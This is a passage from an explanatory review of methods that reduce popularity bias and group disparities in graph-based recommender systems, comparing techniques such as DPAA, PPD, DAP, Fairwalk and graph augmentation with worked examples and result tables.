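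A small change in β can have a large effect on a short list. When ten newcomers who had chosen only X joined the graph, A received 12 of the 14 slots in one-item lists. A keeps all 12 at any β below 1, but just above 1, B gets 13 slots and A gets one. Real catalogues have many items with different scores, so the lists change more gradually, but the size of a correction is still a poor predictor of its effect on exposure. Moderate corrections also had little effect in the simulation by Zeng and colleagues.

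Christoffel and colleagues report that RP3beta makes accurate recommendations and places many long-tail items near the top of the list. It was also one of the two methods that gave long-tail items the most exposure in the Amazon comparison by Anelli and colleagues. It needs no training, so a designer can change β at any time. However, its scores for obscure items are based on very little evidence. B ties with A only because of user 4's choice, and a higher β gives such single choices more influence.

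### Changing the weights of messages

In a graph neural network, the equivalent step is to give messages from popular items less weight. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Neighbor Aggregation for Graph Neural Network in Recommender Systems*, propose a method called NAVIP, which targets past exposure. If a platform shows an item to nearly everyone, a user's choice of it reveals little about that user's taste. NAVIP therefore weights each link by the inverse of its propensity, the estimated chance that the link would arise under the platform's existing policy. Kim and colleagues estimate this from popularity alone:

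propensity(i) = √(d(i) / highest degree of any item)

The weights in each average then add up to 1. In the small graph, X has a propensity of 1 and B has one of 0.5, so user 4's average gives X a weight of 1/3 and B a weight of 2/3.

LightGCN also gives B twice the weight of X, because it too divides by the square root of the item's degree. With this estimate of propensity, NAVIP therefore weights a user's items in the same proportions as LightGCN. The methods differ in how they compute item embeddings. NAVIP takes a plain average of each item's users, so an item's embedding no longer grows with its number of links.

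Kim and colleagues used LightGCN as the base model but compared NAVIP with plain averaging, not with LightGCN's own weights. On a week of logs from Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, applying NAVIP to an already trained model raised NDCG for the top five recommendations by 14%, from 0.190 to 0.217. Using NAVIP during training as well raised it only to 0.192. The researchers suspect that training adapts the starting embeddings to whatever weights the model uses, which cancels much of the effect. On Yahoo song ratings and MovieLens, NDCG changed by about 2% at most with either approach.

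APDA (2023) adjusts link weights during training. *PBiLoss* (2025) describes it as weighting links by an "inverse popularity score" during message passing. According to Islam and colleagues, APDA calculates the weights from the current embeddings, which are noisy early in training. Bad weights then distort the embeddings used to calculate the next weights.

### DPAA

Islam and colleagues designed DPAA, published in May 2026, to avoid this problem. It gives the link between user u and item i the weight

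weight(u, i) = 1 − cos(e(u), e(i))

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Popular items tend to end up close to many users, so their links tend to get low weights. A link with a similarity of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.2, and one with a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.6.

DPAA calculates this weight twice, once from a model that has already finished training, normally a plain LightGCN, and once from the model in training. It then mixes the two:

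weight = b · (pre-trained weight) + (1 − b) · (current weight), where b = Δ / (Δ + C)

Δ is the average distance that the embeddings moved in the most recent pass through the data, and C is a setting. If C is 0.001, then early on, when Δ is 0.009, b is 0.9 and the weight comes mostly from the pre-trained model. Once Δ has fallen to 0.0001, b is 0.09 and the weight comes mostly from the current embeddings.

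By default, DPAA uses these weights only in the first layer. The layer weights described earlier, (l + 1)^η, emphasize the later layers. DPAA also adds a fraction of each node's starting embedding back at every layer to limit over-smoothing.

Islam and colleagues prove that the link weights reduce the influence of popular items, but the proof assumes that popular items have lower average weights. The reduction equals the ratio of the average weights. If an item with 400 links has an average weight of 0.2 and an item with 25 links has an average weight of 0.6, the first item's total influence falls from 16 times the second's to about 5 times, given embeddings of equal length.

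A high similarity can also mean that the user really likes the item, since training is supposed to bring users close to items they like. The formula gives these links a low weight too. On KuaiRec, the least popular half of the videos had higher similarity to their users than the next quarter did, so DPAA would on average reduce the weight of links to the least popular half more.

### Changing the training loss

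Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) applies the same idea as NAVIP to the training loss. With the propensity formula above, an item with a quarter of the top item's links gets twice the top item's weight, so training puts more emphasis on ranking it correctly. Kim and colleagues object that this leaves the neighbor averaging uncorrected.

Lin and colleagues, who found that popularity dominates the leading pattern in a model's scores, penalise that pattern directly. Their method, ReSN, adds a term to the loss:

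new loss = original loss + c · σ1²

Here σ1 is the strength of the leading pattern and c sets the size of the penalty. On the small graph, a matrix factorisation model with two-number embeddings gave user 1 a score of 0.27 for A and 0.32 for B. If the original loss is the squared error over the whole table, setting c to 0.25 shrinks the leading pattern by a fifth and leaves the second unchanged. The scores become 0.19 and 0.29, so B's lead over A doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

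Calculating σ1 exactly at every step is too slow, taking over 16 hours for one pass through the Douban data. Lin and colleagues instead approximate it using a list of the items' total scores, which is quick to compute and nearly matches the leading pattern. With this approximation, a pass takes 2.12 seconds, compared with 2.10 without any penalty.

On ordinary test data, ReSN raised the NDCG of matrix factorisation by 4% to 14% on four datasets and lowered it by about 2% on the fifth, Globo. On test data in which every item appeared about equally often, ReSN raised NDCG by 17% on MovieLens and by 55% to 61% on Douban, Yelp2018 and Gowalla.

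Lin and colleagues also applied ReSN and APDA to LightGCN. On the balanced Gowalla test, APDA raised NDCG from 0.045 to 0.047, and ReSN raised it to 0.072. They explain that APDA corrects only the bias that message passing adds, whereas ReSN acts on a cause that all such models share. This result fits the earlier evidence that most of the amplification does not come from the graph.

### Correcting finished embeddings

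Post-hoc methods leave training alone and edit the embeddings afterwards, so a platform can apply them to a model it already runs. Chen and colleagues developed one called DAP to counter the extra influence that their gradient analysis attributes to popular nodes. After each layer, it sorts all nodes into clusters with similar embeddings and corrects each node v:

corrected e(v) = e(v) − a · cos(e(v), h) · h − b · cos(e(v), l) · l

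Here h is the average embedding of the nodes in v's cluster that have more links than v, scaled to length 1, and l is computed the same way from the nodes with fewer links. The settings a and b control the strength of the correction. The more v resembles the more popular nodes in its cluster, the more of their shared direction DAP removes from v's embedding. The corrected embeddings then go into the next layer.

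Chen and colleagues tuned DAP once for overall accuracy and once for accuracy on long-tail items. The table shows recall in the top 20 for a three-layer LightGCN.

| | Gowalla: all items | Long tail | Yelp2018: all items | Long tail | Amazon-Book: all items | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.182 | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.009 | 0.041 | 0.009 |
| DAP, tuned for all items | 0.183 | 0.054 | 0.063 | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.013 |
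| DAP, tuned for the long tail | 0.167 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.017 |

A mild DAP correction improved results for long-tail items by 24% to 51% without reducing overall accuracy. A stronger correction improved them much more but reduced overall recall by 8% on Gowalla and 10% on Yelp2018. The other correction methods in the study all reduced overall recall. As Chen and colleagues added layers, the long tail's share of recommendation slots rose with DAP but fell in plain LightGCN.

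DAP judges popularity by degree, which treats all of an item's links alike. PPD, which Islam and colleagues released in October 2025, tries to separate the users who chose a popular item because it was popular from those who really like it. For each link, it calculates

popularity score(u, i) = (average similarity of i to all users) − (average similarity of i to u's own choices)

with a further adjustment for pairs of popular items. A hit song that resembles the rest of a user's collection gets a low score, and the same song in a collection of unrelated music gets a high one.

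PPD then calculates two weighted averages of the embeddings of the items each user chose. One gives more weight to links with high popularity scores, and the other to links with low scores. Subtracting a fraction of the second from the first gives a direction that represents popularity's influence on that user. PPD removes the component of the user's embedding along this direction. If the embedding were (3, 4) and the direction ran along the first axis, the result would be (0, 4). PPD does the same for items and then runs the usual message passing on the corrected embeddings.

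### Test data that do not reward popularity

Most studies of recommenders test them on a random sample of past choices. Suppose 20% of listeners would enjoy each of two songs, but the platform has played one to ten times as many people. The promoted song then appears about ten times as often in the test data, so recommending it counts as correct about ten times as often. A method that removes the effect of promotion can therefore look less accurate on this data even if its recommendations suit people better.

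Kim et al. and Lin et al. partly avoid this by sampling the test data so that popular items appear less often. But this resampling can overcorrect. If one song is more popular than another because people like it better, a test in which both appear equally often hides the difference. Resampling also cannot reveal whether users would have liked items the platform never showed them.

Random-exposure test sets address both problems by having people rate items that an experimenter picked at random. For Yahoo! R3, 5,400 users rated ten random songs each. For Coat, 290 users each rated 16 random coats, plus 24 they had picked themselves that serve as training data. In KuaiRec's test set, nearly all of the 1,411 users instead saw nearly all of the 3,327 short videos. A video counts as liked if the user watched for more than twice its length.

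These tests measure accuracy, not equal exposure. If 60% of randomly chosen listeners like one song and 5% like another, the most accurate one-song list for a new user contains the first song. A system that recommends that song to every new user scores well but gives the second song no exposure. The two papers by Islam and colleagues report recall, NDCG and the hit rate (the share of users with at least one correct item in their list) as their main results. High scores on these measures therefore do not show that a method gives the long tail more slots.

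Random-exposure tests are also small. Coat has only 300 items. Each Yahoo! R3 user rated ten of 1,000 songs, so most songs in a user's top 20 have no rating from that user.

### Results with random exposure

DPAA was the most accurate method in its paper on all three datasets. The table shows its lead over the best of eight other correction methods, which include NAVIP, APDA, DAP and IPS but not PPD or ReSN.

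| Measure, top 20 | Coat | KuaiRec | Yahoo! R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | +11.5% | +11.5% | +1.9% |
| NDCG | +8.4% | +23.6% | +2.2% |
| Hit rate | +6.3% | +85.7% | +2.1% |

The 85.7% figure is for one measure on the most skewed dataset, where recall improved by only 11.5%. On Yahoo! R3, the best settings turned off two of the method's main features. C was 0, so the weights came only from the pre-trained model, and η was 0, so all layers had equal weight. The small gain there came from fixed link weights and the added starting embeddings.

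DPAA also improved accuracy over LightGCN for both popular and niche items. On Coat, recall rose from 0.19 to 0.33 for the popular items that account for 80% of the training links, and from 0.001 to 0.12 for the other items. On Yahoo! R3, it rose from 0.234 to 0.247 for popular songs and from 0.010 to 0.019 for niche ones.

The earlier PPD paper used the same three datasets. The next table gives its recall figures, and the last row gives DPAA's from the later paper.

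| Method | Where it acts | Coat | KuaiRec | Yahoo! R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | No correction | 0.1572 | 0.0055 | 0.1403 |
| NAVIP | Message weights | 0.1413 | 0.0006 | 0.1439 |
| APDA | Message weights | 0.1435 | 0.0097 | 0.1392 |
| IPS | Training loss | 0.2296 | 0.0010 | 0.1309 |
| DAP | Finished embeddings | 0.1607 | 0.0289 | 0.1416 |
| PPD | Finished embeddings | 0.2407 | 0.0988 | 0.1505 |
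| DPAA (later paper) | Message weights | 0.2565 | 0.0349 | 0.1479 |

PPD's recall on KuaiRec is nearly three times DPAA's. Any differences in set-up probably do not explain the whole gap, because the best rival method had a recall of about 0.03 in both papers. Without a direct comparison between PPD and DPAA, DPAA's lead over its chosen rivals does not show that it is the best available method.

The ranking of the other methods depends heavily on the dataset. IPS, the oldest and simplest of them, achieved most of PPD's improvement on Coat but did worse than no correction on the other two datasets. NAVIP and APDA change the averaging, which is the part of the model that adds bias, but both were less accurate than plain LightGCN on Coat.

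### Over-correction

Popularity is partly a sign of quality, so removing all its influence discards useful information. Chen et al. and Lin et al. both found that accuracy first rises and then falls as the correction gets stronger. In Lin et al.'s experiments, the share of popular items kept falling after accuracy had peaked. The most accurate setting can therefore leave exposure more unequal than a designer wants, as with the two versions of DAP.

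Islam and colleagues tested over-correction in the DPAA paper, using artificial training data with a known amount of popularity bias. They set aside 30% of KuaiRec's nearly complete data for validation and testing. From the rest, they drew training links so that the chance of drawing a user's link to the video with popularity rank r was proportional to 1/r^s. When s was 0, every video that a user had liked was equally likely to appear. The tenth most popular video had a tenth of the top video's weight when s was 1, and a ten-thousandth when s was 4. The table shows recall in the top 20.

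| s | LightGCN | NAVIP | APDA | DAP | DPAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.202 | 0.156 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.194 | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 0.166 | 0.092 | 0.145 | 0.133 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.037 | 0.115 | 0.050 | 0.121 |
| 9 | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.063 | 0.022 | 0.078 |

The first row shows over-correction most clearly. When s is 0, some videos are more popular than others almost entirely because more people liked them, so there is little exposure bias to remove. NAVIP's recall was 23% lower than LightGCN's, and recall for APDA and DAP was 14% lower. DPAA avoided this loss, but it outperformed LightGCN by only 1% to 3% for values of s up to 3, and by a large margin only when bias was severe.

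Over-correction cannot explain all of the results. Plain LightGCN beat at least six of the eight rivals at every level of bias, including the most severe, where a correction should have helped. Some of the rivals may have had unsuitable settings. When Islam and colleagues applied APDA to LightGCN++, a newer version of the base model, recall at an s of 1 fell from 0.199 to 0.016. In DAP's own paper, the version tuned for overall accuracy outperformed LightGCN on all three datasets, both overall and for the long tail. Researchers who propose a method usually run the competing methods themselves, and independent tests with equal tuning would be more reliable.

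The test of DPAA's parts also needs an independent check. Islam and colleagues tested one version without the link weights and another without the layer weights, and the two had identical recall to four decimal places at four of the ten levels of bias, which is unlikely for two different models. A third version, which applied the link weights at every layer, was usually less accurate than standard DPAA, another sign that a stronger correction can remove useful information.

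A platform that tunes the strength of the correction on ordinary logs will tend to choose one that is too weak, because those logs are themselves biased towards popular items. Random-exposure data avoids this bias, but collecting it means showing some users items they probably don't want.

### Retraining and live use

Methods that change the loss require retraining, as do APDA and DPAA. NAVIP can work without it, as in the first Alexa test. DPAA also slows training, from 20 to 75 seconds per pass through the data on KuaiRec, but only from 1.09 to 1.25 seconds on Coat. It also needs a good pre-trained model. When that model had trained for only 20 passes, DPAA's recall on KuaiRec fell from 0.035 to 0.028, below that of the best rival.

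Post-hoc methods avoid retraining but still take time. PPD took 3 minutes on Yahoo! R3, compared with 14 minutes to train LightGCN. On KuaiRec, it took 112 minutes, almost as long as the 115 minutes needed to train LightGCN. A platform that retrains often would also have to repeat the correction each time.

All of these results, including those from Alexa, come from recorded data, which cannot show whether people would accept the less popular items that a correction adds to their recommendations. Twitter users were more likely to accept suggestions of popular accounts, so recommending obscure items more often may bring those items fewer new links than expected. The tests also do not show what happens after several rounds of retraining, when the new links become training data.

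The closest example from a live platform is Pinterest's random walk, which now gives extra weight to links that lead to little-explored pins. This correction is similar in purpose to RP3beta. The experiment in which Pinterest withheld new pins from some users does not measure the effect of this change. To measure it, Pinterest would have to show new pins to both groups and change the walk for only one of them.

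## Methods that reduce disparities between social groups

A designer can correct for popularity using only the number of links each item has. To reduce a disparity between women and men, or between younger and older people, the designer usually also needs to know who belongs to which group, and has to decide which kind of fairness to aim for.

### Two goals that can conflict

Improving user fairness (equally good recommendations for different groups) can worsen provider fairness (comparable exposure for different groups of creators or sellers), and vice versa. Suppose a music service shows one song each to ten younger and ten older listeners. Songs by famous artists please 40% of younger listeners and 30% of older ones, and songs by local artists please 20% of both groups. At first, the service shows local artists' songs to five of the older listeners and famous artists' songs to everyone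 else.

| Slots for local artists | Younger listeners pleased | Older listeners pleased | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all with older listeners (start) | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| None | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 10, all with older listeners | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 10, half with each group | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

Removing the local artists makes the service fairer to older listeners but leaves those artists with no exposure. Doubling the local artists' slots gives them more exposure but makes the service worse for older listeners and less fair to them. The change in the last row improves both fairness to older listeners and local artists' exposure compared with the start, but only because younger listeners get worse recommendations.

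### Balancing a random walk

Rahman, Surma and colleagues proposed one of the first methods for graphs in *Fairwalk* (2019). The method modifies node2vec, which runs random walks through a network and gives similar embeddings to people who often appear close together on a walk. At each step, Fairwalk picks one of the groups among the current person's neighbours with equal probability, then picks a neighbour from that group.

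Fairwalk modifies the random walk so that it is equally likely to move to each group among a person's neighbours. If a person has eight neighbours from one group and two from another, a plain random walk moves to the larger group 80% of the time, while Fairwalk does so half the time. Under Fairwalk, each of the eight has a 1 in 16 chance of being next and each of the two has a 1 in 4 chance. In tests of friend recommendations on two real datasets, Fairwalk reduced bias by several measures while the recommendations remained useful.

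The equal split can concentrate exposure. If 99 neighbours belong to one group and one to the other, half of all steps lead to that one person, who receives all the exposure that the smaller group gains.

Fairwalk also changes nothing for a person whose neighbours all belong to the same group, which is common where homophily is strong. *CrossWalk* (2021) addresses this problem by giving more weight to links that lead towards the boundary between groups. According to *FairSNA* (2022), a survey of fairness in social network analysis, CrossWalk finds these links by estimating how often walks from each node reach other groups. At the boundary, CrossWalk keeps a fixed probability that a walk stays within its group, whereas with Fairwalk this probability falls to 1 in 5 if a node has neighbours from five groups.

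The same idea works for recommenders that average over similar users. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 method that gives each user equal numbers of neighbours from both groups. In the earlier example of women's and men's film choices, this would lower the share of action films in a typical neighbourhood from 67% to 61%, which is closer to the women's share of 50% but further from the men's 72%.

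### Removing group information from embeddings

Deleting the gender column from a dataset does not hide gender, because the links still partly reveal it. Adversarial filters try to remove this information from the embeddings:

1. The system trains embeddings for users and items as usual.
2. A filter transforms each embedding.
3. A second model, the discriminator, tries to predict the user's gender or age from the filtered embedding.
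4. The two models train against each other. The discriminator learns to predict better, and the filter learns to make it fail while keeping the recommendations accurate.

In a simple version, the filter minimises

recommendation error − λ · discriminator's error

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding the attribute. Boratto and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Wu and colleagues that also hides what the surrounding graph reveals about a user. On MovieLens and Last.FM data, it made attributes such as gender harder to predict without much loss of accuracy.

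Recommendations that hide an attribute can still be better for one group than another. If everyone got only action films, the lists would reveal nothing about gender, but they would match the genre of 72% of men's choices and only 50% of women's. *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* (2021) points out that random numbers would pass the discriminator's test perfectly, so passing it is necessary for unbiased embeddings but not sufficient. The paper adds that training against a discriminator usually makes embeddings less useful.

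Removing sensitive attributes may also remove information about legitimate differences in taste. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (2022) describes a variant that removes all sensitive attributes but lets designers restore some of them for approved purposes. A recommender system could then use gender to recommend clothes but not jobs.

### Adding links to the graph

Graph augmentation aims directly at equal recommendation quality between groups. *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) adds artificial links between users and items for the group that gets worse recommendations. When LightGCN averages over a user's items, it includes the added ones as if the user had chosen them, which changes the user's embedding and therefore the recommendations.

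The method has five steps:

1. Train a graph neural network and freeze its learned values.
2. Compare the groups' accuracy on validation data, a set of choices held out from training, to find the disadvantaged group.
3. List possible new links between that group's users and items they have not chosen. Each link has an adjustable number that determines whether it is in the graph, and at first none of them are.
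4. Calculate new recommendations, and adjust these numbers to reduce the loss below. Repeat until the gap stops shrinking.
5. Use the enlarged graph to make the final recommendations, without retraining the network.

loss = (accuracy of group 1 − accuracy of group 2)² + 0.25 · x / (1 + x)

Accuracy here is a smooth approximation of NDCG, and x measures how much the graph has changed. The second term is meant to keep the changes small, but it cannot exceed 0.25 and reaches 0.24 when x is 24. After that, it does little to limit further links.

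The researchers also tested rules that limit where new links can go. One rule allows new links only for users whose top ten recommendations contained nothing relevant. Another allows links only to the 20% of items the disadvantaged group prefers most.

They tested the method with LightGCN, NGCF and an older graph model, GCMC. On MovieLens, men and younger users got better recommendations. On Last.FM, women and older users did, although each group made up only 42% of users.

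With LightGCN on MovieLens, the version without limits eliminated the gender gap on the validation data and cut the age gap by 74%. On Last.FM, the same version widened the gaps by 164% and 271%, while adding links only for users with no relevant recommendations reduced them by 41% and 97%. With NGCF, no version reduced the age gap on MovieLens. Boratto and colleagues suggest that the graph has less influence on the predictions of NGCF and GCMC, so adding links changes those predictions less.

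The method chooses links using the validation data, so its results on separate test data matter more. For LightGCN on MovieLens, the gender gap was zero on the validation data but 0.014 on the test data, where the model's overall NDCG was 0.135. Some of the links evidently fitted chance patterns in the validation data.

### Newer models and more datasets

The same team repeated the work on a larger scale a year later in *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024), applying the method to nine graph models and five datasets. The table shows results for the two datasets with the most links, each with more than a million. NDCG is on a scale from 0 to 100, and each gap is the difference between two groups' NDCG on test data. The last column shows overall accuracy when the method targeted the gender gap on MovieLens.

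| Model | Last.FM: gender gap | Last.FM: age gap | MovieLens: gender gap | MovieLens: age gap | MovieLens: NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 2.95 → 1.39 | 2.28 → 1.41 | 1.70 → 0.06 | 2.07 → 0.92 | 12.5 → 13.0 |
| HMLET | 3.09 → 1.18 | 3.04 → 1.95 | 1.49 → 0.16 | 2.01 → 0.82 | 12.2 → 12.7 |
| NCL | 1.77 → 0.45 | 2.73 → 1.69 | 1.93 → 1.23 | 2.39 → 1.11 | 12.4 → 12.5 |
| SGL | 2.77 → 2.78 | 3.04 → 2.13 | 1.78 → 0.03 | 1.95 → 1.32 | 12.5 → 13.0 |
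| XSimGCL | 3.17 → 1.03 | 2.99 → 1.65 | 1.71 → 1.13 | 1.93 → 1.94 | 12.0 → 12.2 |
| NGCF | 3.38 → 3.39 | 2.89 → 2.89 | 2.27 → 1.25 | 2.57 → 1.96 | 13.4 → 13.7 |
| DirectAU | 3.02 → 3.02 | 2.19 → 2.17 | 1.27 → 1.27 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 10.2 → 10.2 |
| SVD-GCN | 2.93 → 1.75 | 3.00 → 2.53 | 2.20 → 0.41 | 2.75 → 0.82 | 13.2 → 6.1 |
| AutoCF | 3.31 → 0.63 | 3.16 → 2.02 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 1.15 → 0.63 | 7.1 → 0.04 |

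For the first five models, the gaps usually shrank and accuracy rose or hardly changed. LightGCN's results on MovieLens suggest that men's accuracy did not fall. Overall accuracy rose by 0.46 points, which is the increase expected if men's accuracy stayed the same and women, who were 28% of the users, gained the 1.64 points by which the gap narrowed.

The last two rows show why a gap needs to be read together with accuracy. AutoCF's gender gap on MovieLens almost disappeared because its recommendations became useless to everyone. SVD-GCN lost more than half of its accuracy on MovieLens, possibly because its frozen values suited only the original graph. With DirectAU, the process stopped after adding a few links.

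The method often failed on the other three datasets, which have fewer links and had smaller initial gaps. On check-ins from New York, NGCF's gender gap grew from 0.24 to 1.30 and XSimGCL's from 0.25 to 1.22. On check-ins from Tokyo, SGL's grew from 0.15 to 1.38. On clothing rentals, most age gaps stayed the same or grew slightly. Boratto and colleagues suggest that in small datasets the gap may differ between the validation and test data, so links that narrow the gap in one may not narrow it in the other.

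They also retrained seven other recommenders on enlarged graphs that had worked well for the original models. On MovieLens, the gender gap grew for six of the seven and stayed the same for NeuMF. For the matrix factorisation method BPR, it rose from 1.73 to 2.16, and accuracy fell from 12.2 to 11.6. On Last.FM, the gap also grew for six of the seven. These results weaken the 2023 paper's claim that the added links explain the unfairness by supplying information that the original graph lacks. If the links supplied such information, other models should benefit too. Their effect seems instead to depend on the particular values that one network has learned.

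In the 2024 figures, message passing does not seem to have widened the difference in accuracy between men and women on either dataset. Before any correction, BPR's gender gap was about the same as LightGCN's on MovieLens (1.73 and 1.70) and larger on Last.FM (3.78 and 2.95).

### Re-ranking for both sides

Re-ranking changes only the finished lists, so it works with any recommender. Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo (2022), in *CPFair*, adjust each item's predicted relevance for both kinds of fairness before choosing the top ten:

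new score = predicted relevance ± λ1 · (item's estimated benefit to the user) ± λ2 · (item's exposure)

The sign is plus for a disadvantaged group and minus for an advantaged one. For example, if λ2 is 0.1 and each item's exposure counts as 1, a popular item with a relevance of 0.60 gets a score of 0.50, and a long-tail item with a relevance of 0.50 gets a score of 0.60 and ranks above it.

Naghiaei and colleagues grouped users by activity rather than by social group, comparing the most active 5% with everyone else. They also compared the most popular 20% of items with the long tail. They used eight datasets and four recommenders, none of which was a graph neural network. The table gives averages over the four recommenders on Epinion, a review site, and on the Gowalla check-ins. The user gap is the difference between the two user groups' NDCG scores, divided by the sum of those scores.

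| Re-ranking for | Epinion: NDCG | User gap | Long-tail share | Gowalla: NDCG | User gap | Long-tail share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.036 | 0.38 | 8% | 0.053 | 0.22 | 27% |
| Users only | 0.037 | 0.34 | 8% | 0.056 | 0.17 | 27% |
| Items only | 0.036 | 0.39 | 14% | 0.051 | 0.23 | 36% |
| Both | 0.036 | 0.35 | 14% | 0.054 | 0.15 | 37% |

Helping only the items slightly widened the gap between users. The conflict was clearest for one matrix factorisation method on Epinion, where the long tail's share rose from 17% to 38% but the user gap grew from 0.43 to 0.46. Helping only the users had almost no effect on the long tail. Pursuing both goals achieved most of the benefit of each, with little or no loss of average accuracy.

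Active users are only 5% of the total, so that average barely reflects their loss. When Naghiaei and colleagues re-ranked NeuMF's lists on Epinion for both goals, NDCG fell from 0.084 to 0.075 for active users and rose only from 0.043 to 0.044 for the others. Most of the reduction in the gap therefore came from worse recommendations for active users. The formula makes this more likely because it subtracts the benefit to active users from their items' scores.

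Platforms could use the same formula for gender or age, but the results might differ. In *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo, 2024), the same researchers also grouped users by how mainstream their tastes were, and the size of the improvement depended on how they defined the groups.

### Fragile gains and missing code

Changing a few links can widen a gap between groups as well as close it. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Robustness in Fairness of GNN-based Recommender Systems against Attacks*, Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues summarise tests from 2024 in which they simulated an attacker who knows the model and adds or deletes links to make its recommendations less fair. The tests covered the models GCMC, LightGCN and NGCF on data about films, music and insurance products.

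Small changes widened the accuracy gap between gender or age groups but had much less effect on the gap in exposure between popular and long-tail items. Provider fairness may look more robust only because it was already poor and had less room to get worse. NGCF's user fairness was the hardest to damage. NGCF was also one of the models that helpful links improved least in the 2023 study. Both results would make sense if its predictions depend less on the graph.

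Published results can also be hard to check. In a 2022 study, Boratto and colleagues collected 15 methods for user fairness from leading conferences and journals, and could reproduce only 8 with reasonable effort. For several of these, they had to ask the original researchers for working code. Missing or incomplete code was enough for a method to count as not reproducible, so the other 7 may still work as reported.

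Boratto and colleagues tested the eight methods on the same MovieLens and Last.FM data, using two definitions of fairness. The first was equal accuracy between groups, and the second was predictions that do not depend on the group. The methods did not consistently reduce accuracy, but only a few substantially reduced unfairness, and they rarely did so by both definitions. Methods that succeeded by the second definition often did not succeed by the first, which supports the objection to adversarial filters. The smaller group did not always get the worse recommendations, so a platform should measure the gap before deciding which group to help.

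### Sensitive data and overlapping groups

Fairwalk, adversarial filters and graph augmentation all need group labels, which many people prefer not to give and few public datasets contain. Researchers therefore often reuse the same datasets. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) counts 27 papers on user fairness that used MovieLens. The Last.FM data in the 2022 comparison had only 268 users.

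The methods differ in how many group labels they need. An adversarial filter needs them for training, but a platform could then apply the trained filter to users who have not given their gender. Graph augmentation needs labels showing which users are in the disadvantaged group, and Fairwalk needs a group label for every neighbour it might visit.

Most tests also divide users into just two groups, such as men and women or younger and older users. This can hide unfairness to people with a particular combination of traits, such as younger women. Suppose the four combinations of gender and age are equally common, and accuracy is 10% for younger women and older men but 20% for older women and younger men. Women and men then both average 15%, as do younger and older users, so neither comparison reveals the difference in accuracy.

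Graph augmentation could handle this case, because the 2023 loss can average the squared gaps over every pair of groups. However, dividing 268 users into four groups would leave about 67 in each, too few to measure small differences in accuracy reliably.

Another approach avoids group labels by looking for individuals who get poor recommendations. In *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System*, Baidya, Patra and Dash (2026) start with users who have few past choices or for whom LightGCN has low accuracy. For each of these users, the method temporarily adds links to items that a second recommender predicts the user would like, then trains LightGCN with those links. The final model trains on added links only for users whose links improved their own accuracy or the average accuracy across all users.

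Users with fewer past choices get more new links. In the experiments, a user with an average number of choices gets 10 new links, and one with a quarter of the average gets 20.

The table shows NDCG for the top ten recommendations.

| Dataset | Selected users: LightGCN | Selected users: with added links | All users: LightGCN | All users: with added links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | 0.163 | 0.216 | 0.184 | 0.199 |
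| Amazon beauty products | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.065 |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.132 | 0.133 |

On the smaller MovieLens dataset, the trial step selected only 27 of 943 users. Without it, the method added links for 372 users, and accuracy fell for both those users and the rest.

The largest gains need confirmation. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, adding links for 27 users raised accuracy by about 8% for the other 916, a surprisingly large effect. Baidya and colleagues tuned the settings for adding links but kept LightGCN's standard settings, which may have made the original model look weaker than it is, especially on Amazon. On the largest dataset, accuracy rose by 5% for the selected users and the overall average hardly changed.

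Helping the people who get the worst recommendations may not close a gap between social groups, since those people could come from every group. Baidya and colleagues did not report results by gender or age.

### When a fair graph costs no accuracy

Another way to reduce disparities is to correct the graph before any system uses it. Navarro and colleagues study how to infer a graph's unknown links from data about its nodes, while limiting how much the links favour particular pairs of groups. Their group measure compares the average link weight within each group with the average link weight between groups.

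They proved that if the true graph already meets the fairness limit, imposing the limit does not worsen the guarantee on accuracy. If the true graph exceeds the limit, some error is unavoidable. Suppose 15% of pairs within each group are linked, compared with 5% of pairs across groups, and the limit allows a difference of 2 percentage points. Lowering the within-group rate to 7% in the estimated graph could meet the limit, but the estimate would then miss more than half of the real links within groups.

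Tests on artificial graphs with 40 nodes and two groups showed the same pattern. The methods that limited group bias were about as accurate as the method with no limit when half of the true links ran between the groups, but less accurate when 20% or 80% did. In another test, the true graph was fair but the data about its nodes became more and more biased. As the bias grew, the method with no limit lost the most accuracy and fairness.

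If Navarro and colleagues' method were applied to a recommender, its effect would depend on why men's and women's links differ. If past promotion caused the difference and their tastes are alike, a more balanced graph would be closer to what people want, and fairness might not reduce accuracy. If their tastes differ, balancing the links would remove useful information. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from records of past choices, but they could by showing people random items. Navarro and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs and on companies in the S&P 500 stock index, not on recommenders, so its value for recommenders is still unknown.
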